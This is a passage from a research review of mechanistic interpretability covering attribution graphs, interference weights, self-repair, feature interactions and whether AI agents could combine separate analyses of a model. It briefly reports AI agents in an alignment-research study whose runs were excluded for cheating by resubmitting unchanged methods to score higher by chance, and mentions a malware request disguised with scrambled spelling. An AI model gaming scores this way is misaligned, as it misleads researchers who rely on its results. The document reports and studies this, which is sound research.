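One way to measure how much a behaviour rests on many weak contributions is to vary how many nodes are kept in an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". Their completeness scores count both pruned nodes and error nodes as unexplained.

| Nodes kept | Completeness score | Gain per 10 extra nodes |
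|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 | |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 | 0.043 |
| 137 | 0.83 | 0.016 |
| 236 | 0.87 | 0.004 |

Adding another 181 nodes to the default graph raises the score by only 0.17, and each node added in the last step contributes about a tenth as much as one added in the first. These scores measure influence within the replacement model, so they don't show how much the original model depends on each node. The paper's simplified diagrams contain even less than the pruned graphs. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams because they leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as those that recognise a maths problem.

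Error nodes make the tail harder to measure. Each one combines everything the dictionary missed at one layer and token, and its size doesn't show whether that was one strong feature or thousands of weak ones. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The prompt was unlike ordinary text, and a better dictionary might have left smaller errors, so a large error is only weak evidence that the mechanism is diffuse.

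An earlier method showed a similar gap between the units that reproduce a behaviour and the units that people explain. In 2024, Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits, which are built from SAE features and error nodes. They scored a circuit's faithfulness by setting everything outside it to its average activation and calculating

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

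About 100 features were enough to explain most of a model's performance on a task such as making a verb agree with its subject. But the circuits that the researchers interpreted in detail had a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning they recovered about a fifth of the performance. Removing the residual stream's error nodes did much more damage than removing those for the MLPs and attention modules.

Components with weak individual effects can matter a great deal as a group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a drop of 1.44 when they ablated the 118 heads outside the Mary-and-John circuit. That averages only about 0.012 per head, which an analyst testing heads one at a time could easily dismiss.

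### Why unrelated features are connected

An attribution graph covers one prompt. To explain a model's behaviour on every prompt, an analyst would have to examine the virtual weights between all its features, and many of these weights are a by-product of superposition.

Suppose a residual stream with two dimensions connects three sources to three outputs, one to one. The sources write along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and each output reads along its own source's direction. Each source has a virtual weight of 1 to its own output, but sources 1 and 2 also have weights of 0.6 and 0.8 to output 3. These extra connections have no function. They exist because three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so they would remain even with a perfect feature dictionary.

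Researchers call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions. Ameisen and colleagues saw signs of them in their 18-layer model, where a feature for saying the name of a game had strong connections to many features with no clear relation to games. They examined the connections of 1,000 features and found that even among the top millionth of positive weights by size, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text.

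TWERA weights each connection by how strongly its two features are active together. This moved more interpretable connections to the top of the list, but it also promoted some whose virtual weights were extremely small, so the new ranking depended heavily on which features occur together. We can't tell from coactivation alone whether a connection improves the model's predictions.

### Size, effectiveness and helpfulness

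Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured this directly in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, kept the transcoder's error as a separate correction, and rewrote the model as virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

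The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the model must predict "E" after "IN". Three paths contribute to the output. The direct path from the current token ranks "Mrs" highest, the attention path ranks "ely" highest and the MLP path ranks "ATION" highest. "E" ranks first in the output because it is the only continuation that all three paths score fairly highly, much as 95 does in the addition example.

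The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" points to "utions". This ending never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever the weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse. The direct path runs from tokens to tokens, so an imperfect feature dictionary can't be the cause. To separate such weights from useful ones, Turner and colleagues compared three properties:

- **Size** is the virtual weight itself.
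- **Effectiveness** is an estimate of how much removing the weight would change the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse.
- **Helpfulness** is the average rise in the model's prediction loss when they remove the weight. A negative value means that the weight is harmful.

For a weight w that points directly to an output token, effectiveness is

½ w² E[s²p(1 − p)]

where s is the activation of the source, p is the probability the model gives the token, and E is the average over a large amount of text. Suppose s is always 1. A weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0002, while a weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.4 has an effectiveness of 0.03. The second weight is a quarter of the size but 150 times as effective. Other paths outvote "utions" in the same way, and its weight is about a thousand times less effective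 than the most effective weights from "IN".

Helpfulness also depends on how often the token is the right answer. Removing the weight changes the loss on one prediction by

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if the token is correct

and by the logarithm alone if it is not. With sw = 1 and p = 0.2, the loss rises by 0.865 when the token is correct and falls by 0.135 when it is wrong. Such a weight is helpful on average only if the token is correct more than 13.5% of the time. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so Turner and colleagues needed about a billion tokens to estimate their average effects.

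Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and raised "E" to second place, behind "T", so the top of the list consisted of plausible upper-case continuations. Size was sometimes a good guide too. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text pointed to fragments of Chinese characters and were very helpful. Some fairly effective weights were harmful, but in a random sample the most effective weights were all helpful, and in each type of connection the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

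Large weights can also cancel. One feature responds to new lines in code, but an analyst who read only its largest positive weights would think it tracks position in the text. Those weights come from text positions, and attention supplies position information with the opposite sign, so the two inputs nearly cancel. The feature relies on attention to signal that the text is code, and negative weights from other whitespace tokens stop it from responding to those tokens.

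### How many weights the tiny model needs

The model has 2.9 million parameters, but writing out all its virtual weights gives about 331 million. The direct path, for example, has 16.8 million connections between pairs of tokens. The model produces them all from two tables of about one million numbers each, so it can't adjust each connection separately.

Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights first and measured the loss on new text. They also used a random sample of 7,765 weights to estimate what share of the weights would preserve most of the total helpfulness. Multiplying these shares by 331 million gives the counts in the table.

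| Criterion | Share of weights kept | Number of weights | Multiple of the original parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss rises by about 0.01 | 30% | 99 million | 34 |
| Loss rises by about 0.07 | 15% | 50 million | 17 |
| Keep 99% of helpfulness | 13.6% | 45 million | 16 |
| Keep 90% of helpfulness | 2.43% | 8 million | 3 |

The increases in loss are small. Guessing every token with equal probability would give a loss of 8.32, and the trained model's loss is 3.38, an improvement of 4.94. Removing 70% of the weights loses about 0.2% of that improvement, and removing 85% loses about 1.4%. Keeping only 1% of the weights, roughly the original parameter count, severely damaged the model.

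About 8 million weights supply 90% of the total helpfulness, and another 37 million supply the next 9%, so the average weight in the second group contributes about 1/46 as much as one in the first. Whether explaining 8 million weights is enough depends on how much error an analyst will accept. The figure is also a projection, because calculating every weight's helpfulness required too much computation even for this model, and nobody has built a model reduced to those weights and tested it. The estimate adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

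Interference does little damage to the predictions. In the sample, the harmful weights' total effect was about one-thirteenth of the helpful weights' total. The number of helpful weights is a bigger problem for an analyst. Nearly half of all weights (47.6%) had positive average helpfulness. Many of those values were too small to distinguish from zero, but even the statistically clear cases made up tens of percent of the weights. A perfect filter for interference would therefore still leave tens of millions of connections in a one-layer model.

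Turner and colleagues suspect that the cause is the choice of units, and that a better way of scoring the weights would not help much. The same computation can need many weights in one set of units and few in another. Suppose any of 100 tokens that end a word can precede any of 100 tokens that begin one. Connecting the tokens directly takes 10,000 weights. With one feature for "word ending" and one for "word beginning", it takes 201 weights, with 100 into the first feature, one between the two features and 100 out of the second. The model may use categories like these, such as languages or parts of speech. Its four attention heads probably each do several jobs, and some of its transcoder features are polysemantic, so the units could be improved.

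This reply is reasonable but so far unproven. Finding a sparser set of units would support it, and Turner and colleagues suggest using their measures to recognise such a set. Decomposing the parameters, as VPD does, would not automatically remove interference, because the resulting components also communicate through the residual stream. We also can't infer from one small model, trained on about 98 million tokens, how the share of useful weights changes with scale.

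### When separate effects do not add up

Counting weak contributions is simplest if their effects add. Researchers measure departures from this with an interaction term. If E(A) and E(B) are the effects of ablating parts A and B separately, and E(A, B) is the effect of ablating both, the interaction is

I(A, B) = E(A, B) − E(A) − E(B)

Suppose A and B can each raise the right answer's score by 2, and the model needs only one of them. Removing either part changes nothing, but removing both lowers the score by 2, so the interaction is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2. An analyst who tested the parts separately would conclude that neither matters. If the model needed both parts, removing either one would lower the score by 2, and so would removing both. The interaction would be 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, and adding the separate effects would give twice the true total.

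Research on self-repair showed that the first case occurs in real models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) pointed out that self-repair makes it unclear whether the layer that produced an output in the intact model or the layer that took over after ablation is responsible for it. The ability is also puzzling because such ablations never occur in ordinary use. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on general text and found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect.

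Researchers have identified two reasons why a network partly compensates for the removal of an attention head, neither of which requires a dedicated backup component. First, normalisation divides the residual stream by its size, so if removing a head shrinks that size from 10 to 9, every remaining contribution becomes about 11% larger. Second, small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output do less cancelling once the head is gone.

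On the Mary-and-John task, Gong and colleagues found that heads nobody had labelled as backups compensated for about as much of the loss as the labelled ones. Before ablation, the three main name movers directly contributed 2.52 to the margin, yet removing them lowered it only from 2.57 to 2.29. The contribution of the eight backup name movers rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11, and that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39, a gain of 1.16. Gong and colleagues report only the total for these 133 heads, so we can't tell whether many of them changed slightly or a few that normally reduce the margin stopped doing so.

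Finding such parts requires measuring the model after it has been damaged. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup head can look identical to an irrelevant one in every per-unit measurement of the intact model. Their method, CoAx, ablates each candidate head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and ranks the candidates by how much their effect grows. This growth combines the candidate's interactions with every subset of the removed heads, so CoAx doesn't need to test each combination.

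CoAx ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Its top eight heads included four of the eight documented backups. But the analyst must already know which heads to remove. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the 94% fell to about 40%, which is worse than chance. Across 12 tests covering four kinds of mechanism, CoAx scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair each head did, so the method is much less reliable outside the circuit that inspired it.

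### Interactions among features

Attention heads are large units that often do several jobs, so they might interact more than features do. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested SAE features in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on six behaviours. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token, removed random subsets, and recorded how the language model's score for the right answer changed. They fitted one model of these changes that summed 16 separate effects and another that also included a term for each of the 120 pairs, then tested both on new subsets.

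In the main comparison, the additive model left a median of 1.5% to 8.2% of the variance unexplained, depending on the language model and behaviour. Adding pair terms explained more than half of the remainder in most settings. It also improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. To check whether the features were good units, Ma and colleagues described the same part of the activation with randomly rotated directions. The additive model did worse with these in all 18 cases, which is good evidence that SAE features are better suited to separate study than arbitrary directions.

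However, an interaction can be sizeable even if it accounts for a small percentage of the variance. Suppose the score is 0 with neither of two features, 1 with either alone and 3 with both. The pair's joint effect is 50% larger than the sum of the separate effects, but the best additive model still explains about 95% of the variance. That model gives each feature an average effect of 1.5, although either feature alone raises the score by only 1.

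Additivity also depends on the layer and the size of the change. On a simple copying task in GPT-2 small, the unexplained share fell from 30% at layer 4 to 1.3% at layer 10. It fell similarly in most other models, probably in part because features in later layers have fewer layers left in which to interact. In Llama, though, it rose from 20% to 26%. Removing only half of each feature's contribution made the effects more additive in eight of nine settings.

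Steering produced much stronger interactions. Ma and colleagues added up to 16 published feature directions to Llama at different layers and measured its accuracy on 1,400 difficult multiple-choice questions. The additive model left 64% of the variance unexplained, and adding pairwise interactions reduced this to 39%. Some of the unexplained variance is error from fitting the models to a limited sample, but the effect of each direction alone was still a poor guide to the effect of several together.

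The removal experiments covered only the strongest features and held everything else fixed, including the SAE's error, so they don't show whether hundreds of weaker features have a substantial combined effect. The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of features. The 235 features active on an average token in Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest CLT form 27,495 pairs.

These interactions might have a simpler common structure. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, built interactions into the dictionary itself. PolySAE extends an SAE's usual sum with terms for products of two or three feature strengths:

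x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σᵢⱼₖ zᵢzⱼzₖcᵢⱼₖ

Here b is a constant, aᵢ is feature i's direction, bᵢⱼ and cᵢⱼₖ are the directions for pairs and triples of features, and λ₂ and λ₃ are the weights on the pair and triple terms. If "star" has a strength of 2 and "coffee" a strength of 3, their pair term has a strength of 6 and can point towards "Starbucks", a direction that neither feature has alone. An ordinary SAE would need a separate "Starbucks" feature to represent that direction.

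Giving every combination its own direction would take far too many parameters, so PolySAE builds them all from a small set of shared directions. Koromilas and colleagues found that 64 shared interaction directions captured most of the structure and increased the parameter count by about 3% for GPT-2 small. Across four language models, PolySAE's features improved the accuracy of simple classifiers by about 8% on average, with similar reconstruction error. The strength of the learned interactions had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often features occurred together, so the interactions did not simply reflect common pairs.

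These results concern how features combine in an activation, whereas Ma and colleagues measured how they combine in the model's later computation. A model could store two features additively and still use them together nonlinearly. Nobody has yet tested whether interactions in behaviour also share a few dozen directions. If they did, an analyst would not have to study thousands of pairs.

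## Can separate analyses be added up, by people or by many AI systems?

To explain a model, analysts have to describe each unit, describe how the units connect, and check that the combined account predicts what the model does. Many people or AI systems can easily divide up the work of describing single units. Dividing up the work on connections is harder because there are so many of them, and it is uncertain how much extra analysts help with the checking.

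### How the number of connections grows

Any n units form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The default attribution graph for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA" has 55 nodes, which form 55 × 54 / 2 = 1,485 pairs. One person could look through these in a few days. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has ten million features, which form about 50 trillion pairs. A million AI systems, each examining one pair per second, would need about 19 months to examine them all, and this would not include groups of three.

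Researchers restrict the analysis to one task, count only active features, or group features into supernodes. The table shows how much each can help.

| What the analyst considers | Units | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature in the dictionary | 10 million | 50 trillion |
| Features prominent on two-digit addition | 2,931 | 4.3 million |
| Features active on an average token | 88 | 3,828 |
| Supernodes in a small graph | 8 | 28 |

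Each shortcut leaves work to be done later. An account of addition doesn't cover what the same features do in other tasks, so someone has to combine it with accounts of those tasks. A map of active features covers only one prompt and omits features that other features suppressed. Supernodes also usually apply to only one prompt. A sparsely connected CLT would avoid some of this by giving one map for all prompts, but if each of ten million features kept 100 connections, the map would have a billion connections.

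### Describing single units

CLT-Forge, software by Draye and colleagues, already divides the job of describing features among many workers, each with its own subset. Each worker runs through about ten million tokens of text, records the passages that activate each of its features most strongly, and can pass them to a language model to describe. The workers don't need to communicate until the end, when the software merges their records into one database, so twice as many workers can describe about twice as many features in the same time.

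The descriptions may still be wrong if the workers see too little. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, first labelled the "6 + 9" feature "sums ending in 5" and corrected the label after plotting the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums. Of these, 1,000 end in 5, but only 100 add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, in that order. A case such as 7 + 8, whose sum ends in 5 but which does not fit "6 + 9", is enough to tell the two labels apart. One analyst could make this correction alone, but only after realising that the feature was part of an addition mechanism and should be tested on addition.

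AI systems can label groups of neurons as well as an expert when they get suitable information. Arora and colleagues gave a language model the same data the expert had used to label their groups of neurons for the question about Dallas. The model's labels were about as good as the expert's at predicting which tokens activated a group (an average correlation of 0.77 against 0.78) and better at predicting the group's effect on the output (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison favours the model somewhat, because the researchers kept the best-scoring of its 20 attempts at each label.

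### Describing connections

Researchers have also automated the grouping of features into supernodes. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, do this by testing each feature on several related prompts. Their method, which they first posted in 2025, has four steps:

1. Take the attribution graph for a prompt such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is".
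2. Have a language model write four or five similar prompts that vary the concepts, such as "A state in the United States is Texas".
3. Measure every feature on these prompts and use fixed rules to assign it a role. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" detects that word, while a late-layer feature that peaks on small words just before "capital" promotes "capital" as the next word.
4. Merge features that have the same role and name.

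On the Dallas prompt, this put 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight supernodes. The resulting graph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human-annotated graph for the same prompt scored 0.70 and 0.30 but used only 21 features, so the automated graph's higher scores are probably due in large part to its size.

Birardi and Paulo then tested whether the groups did what their names implied. They suppressed the groups for one state and amplified the groups for another, to see whether Gemma 2 2B would switch to the second state's capital. They compared the results with two controls. One used random features from outside the relevant groups, with as many in each layer as the labelled groups had. The other used the graph's most influential features, whatever they represented, with the same total influence as the labelled groups.

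The model switched to the intended capital in 72.8% of 2,450 swaps. For the 49 swaps that targeted Texas, Birardi and Paulo could also use the human annotations. The automated groups succeeded 40 times and the human groups 38 times. Random features never succeeded, and the most influential features succeeded at most six times. This is good evidence that the groups have the right content, although the human groups covered only the target state, and the automated method supplied the other state's groups in both cases.

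In three of the four subjects that Birardi and Paulo studied, the random features used as a control suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did. An analyst who checked only whether an ablation damaged the answer could therefore have mistaken random features for the mechanism.

Combining the groups was less straightforward than finding them, because a group with a sensible label could still make the intervention worse when added to the others. For each swap, Birardi and Paulo tried intervening on every combination of the city, state and capital groups at several strengths, and counted the swap as successful if any attempt worked. Using all three kinds of group was best in only 15% of cases. In general, leaving out the group for the item named in the prompt raised the success rate by 14 to 33 percentage points.

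All four subjects involve two-step factual recall, and the method worked on most swaps for only two, US states and books. Arithmetic is a harder test because researchers already know what a good account should contain. Patel and colleagues applied their own automated grouping to about 200 addition prompts and had a language model sort the 1,885 resulting group names. Only 12 names referred to an arithmetic mechanism. About 65% referred to tokens in the prompt, such as particular digits or the plus sign, and 29% referred to outputting a number.

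These groups still did well on the two tests that Patel and colleagues had used to compare automated and human groups. On a sample of 20 graphs, the judging model picked the right feature 87% of the time and the right text 70% of the time, compared with 10% and 50% for guessing. These scores show that the features in a group resemble one another, but groups can score well even when they don't help explain how the model adds.

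### Checking the combined account

Checking whether separate analyses add up requires predicting what the whole model will do. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt in which a user has five pills left over from breakfast and has forgotten which one to take next. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes recommends taking all five. The researchers traced many variants of the prompt, sorted the important neurons into 20 groups and labelled the groups automatically. They then turned each group off or doubled its activity, and measured how often the model gave harmful advice.

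| Label of the group | Harmful advice with the group off | Harmful advice with the group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | 28% | 28% |
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

Turning off the "pills safety redirect" group made harmful advice much more common, as its label suggests. But turning off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice, and turning off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled its frequency. Anyone relying on these two labels would probably have predicted the opposite. The pipeline had already described and grouped the neurons, but only the interventions showed that some of its descriptions were a poor guide to behaviour.

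The systems that Arora, Patel and their colleagues built follow fixed steps and do not choose their next experiment. Birardi and Paulo suggest that an agent could choose each new probe based on the last result, but they leave this for future work. In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) studied a related task in which AI agents do choose their own experiments. They planted two or three bugs in the weights of each of 42 small networks. An agent had 25 minutes and could run the network 50 times, but was not told that anything was wrong.

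The best agent, which used GPT-6.2 Astra, recovered 80% of the lost performance on average, while most models recovered between 10% and 38%. Agents usually found the bugs, but they often undid correct repairs that had not yet improved the score. If a network needs two repairs before it works, each repair can look useless when an agent tests it alone, which is the same problem that interactions cause in ablation studies.

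### Indirect evidence from other AI research

AI systems have done well in safety research when the goal is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy, in small models. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed and tested training methods, and shared their results and code so they could build on one another's work.

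The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared them with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. They also excluded 2.4% of the agents' runs for cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

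AI systems have done less well at judging which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals in 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had expressed strong preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test can't rank the models reliably.

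In another test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

All of this evidence is indirect. Reducing sycophancy doesn't require explaining how a model produces it, and choosing between proposals is different from combining thousands of findings about one network. The results suggest that AI systems are much more useful on tasks where they can measure progress, but don't show whether assembling an account of a model is one of those tasks.

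### Whether AI systems could put the pieces together

The best argument that separate analyses could be added up is that the main obstacle for people is volume. Nobody can keep thousands of descriptions in mind, but an AI system can search them all and run interventions continuously. Patel and colleagues had a model annotate 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, which would cost $50 at their usual rate of about 5 cents per graph. A person taking one to two hours per graph would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours. Another model then rated the graphs and selected ten for people to review, two of which were interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model being studied completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water.

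Researchers could also make integration easier to measure. Birardi and Paulo scored 44,596 interventions automatically. Agents could in principle try to improve such a score, as the agents in Chen and colleagues' study did. Those agents shared what they learned, which suggests that parallel workers can do more than produce separate lists. Faro and colleagues report rapid improvement from one model release to the next.

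The opposing argument is that integration has to happen largely in sequence. Analysts often can't choose the next experiment until they understand the last one, and changing one part of the account can alter the meaning of the others. Suppose that describing units takes 10,000 hours, which analysts can divide freely, and that combining the descriptions takes 100 hours, which they can't. A hundred analysts would finish in 200 hours and ten thousand would finish in 101, so a workforce 100 times larger would only halve the time. *Bench the Weights* gives this view some support, because one model's score rose from 25% to 83% when it had two hours to work instead of 25 minutes. However, the result doesn't show that extra agents would have helped as much as extra time.

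Combining separate analyses may also be hard to score. The addition groups did well on standard tests while missing the mechanism, and a correct partial explanation may predict no better than a wrong one until the remaining parts are in place. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that AI systems can take over research tasks with an easily checked numerical result, but that people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving. If people have to make that decision repeatedly while building an account of a model, adding AI workers will help least with the slowest stage of the work.

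An experiment could distinguish between these views by varying the number of AI analysts, say from one to 1,000, who study an unexplained behaviour for the same amount of time. In one version, a simple formula would add up their separate measurements. In another, AI systems would combine the findings and run further tests. For comparison, a single system with the same total computing budget would work alone for longer. Each resulting explanation would have to predict the results of new interventions, including many that change several units at once. For example, a successful explanation of the eleven name movers would have to predict the full effect of ablating them together, about half of which is missing from the sum of their separate effects.

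If predictions about joint changes kept improving as more analysts joined, and the team did better than the single system, that would be strong evidence that AI systems can share the work of combining separate analyses. If the descriptions of units improved but these predictions did not, the difficulty would lie in combining the descriptions.
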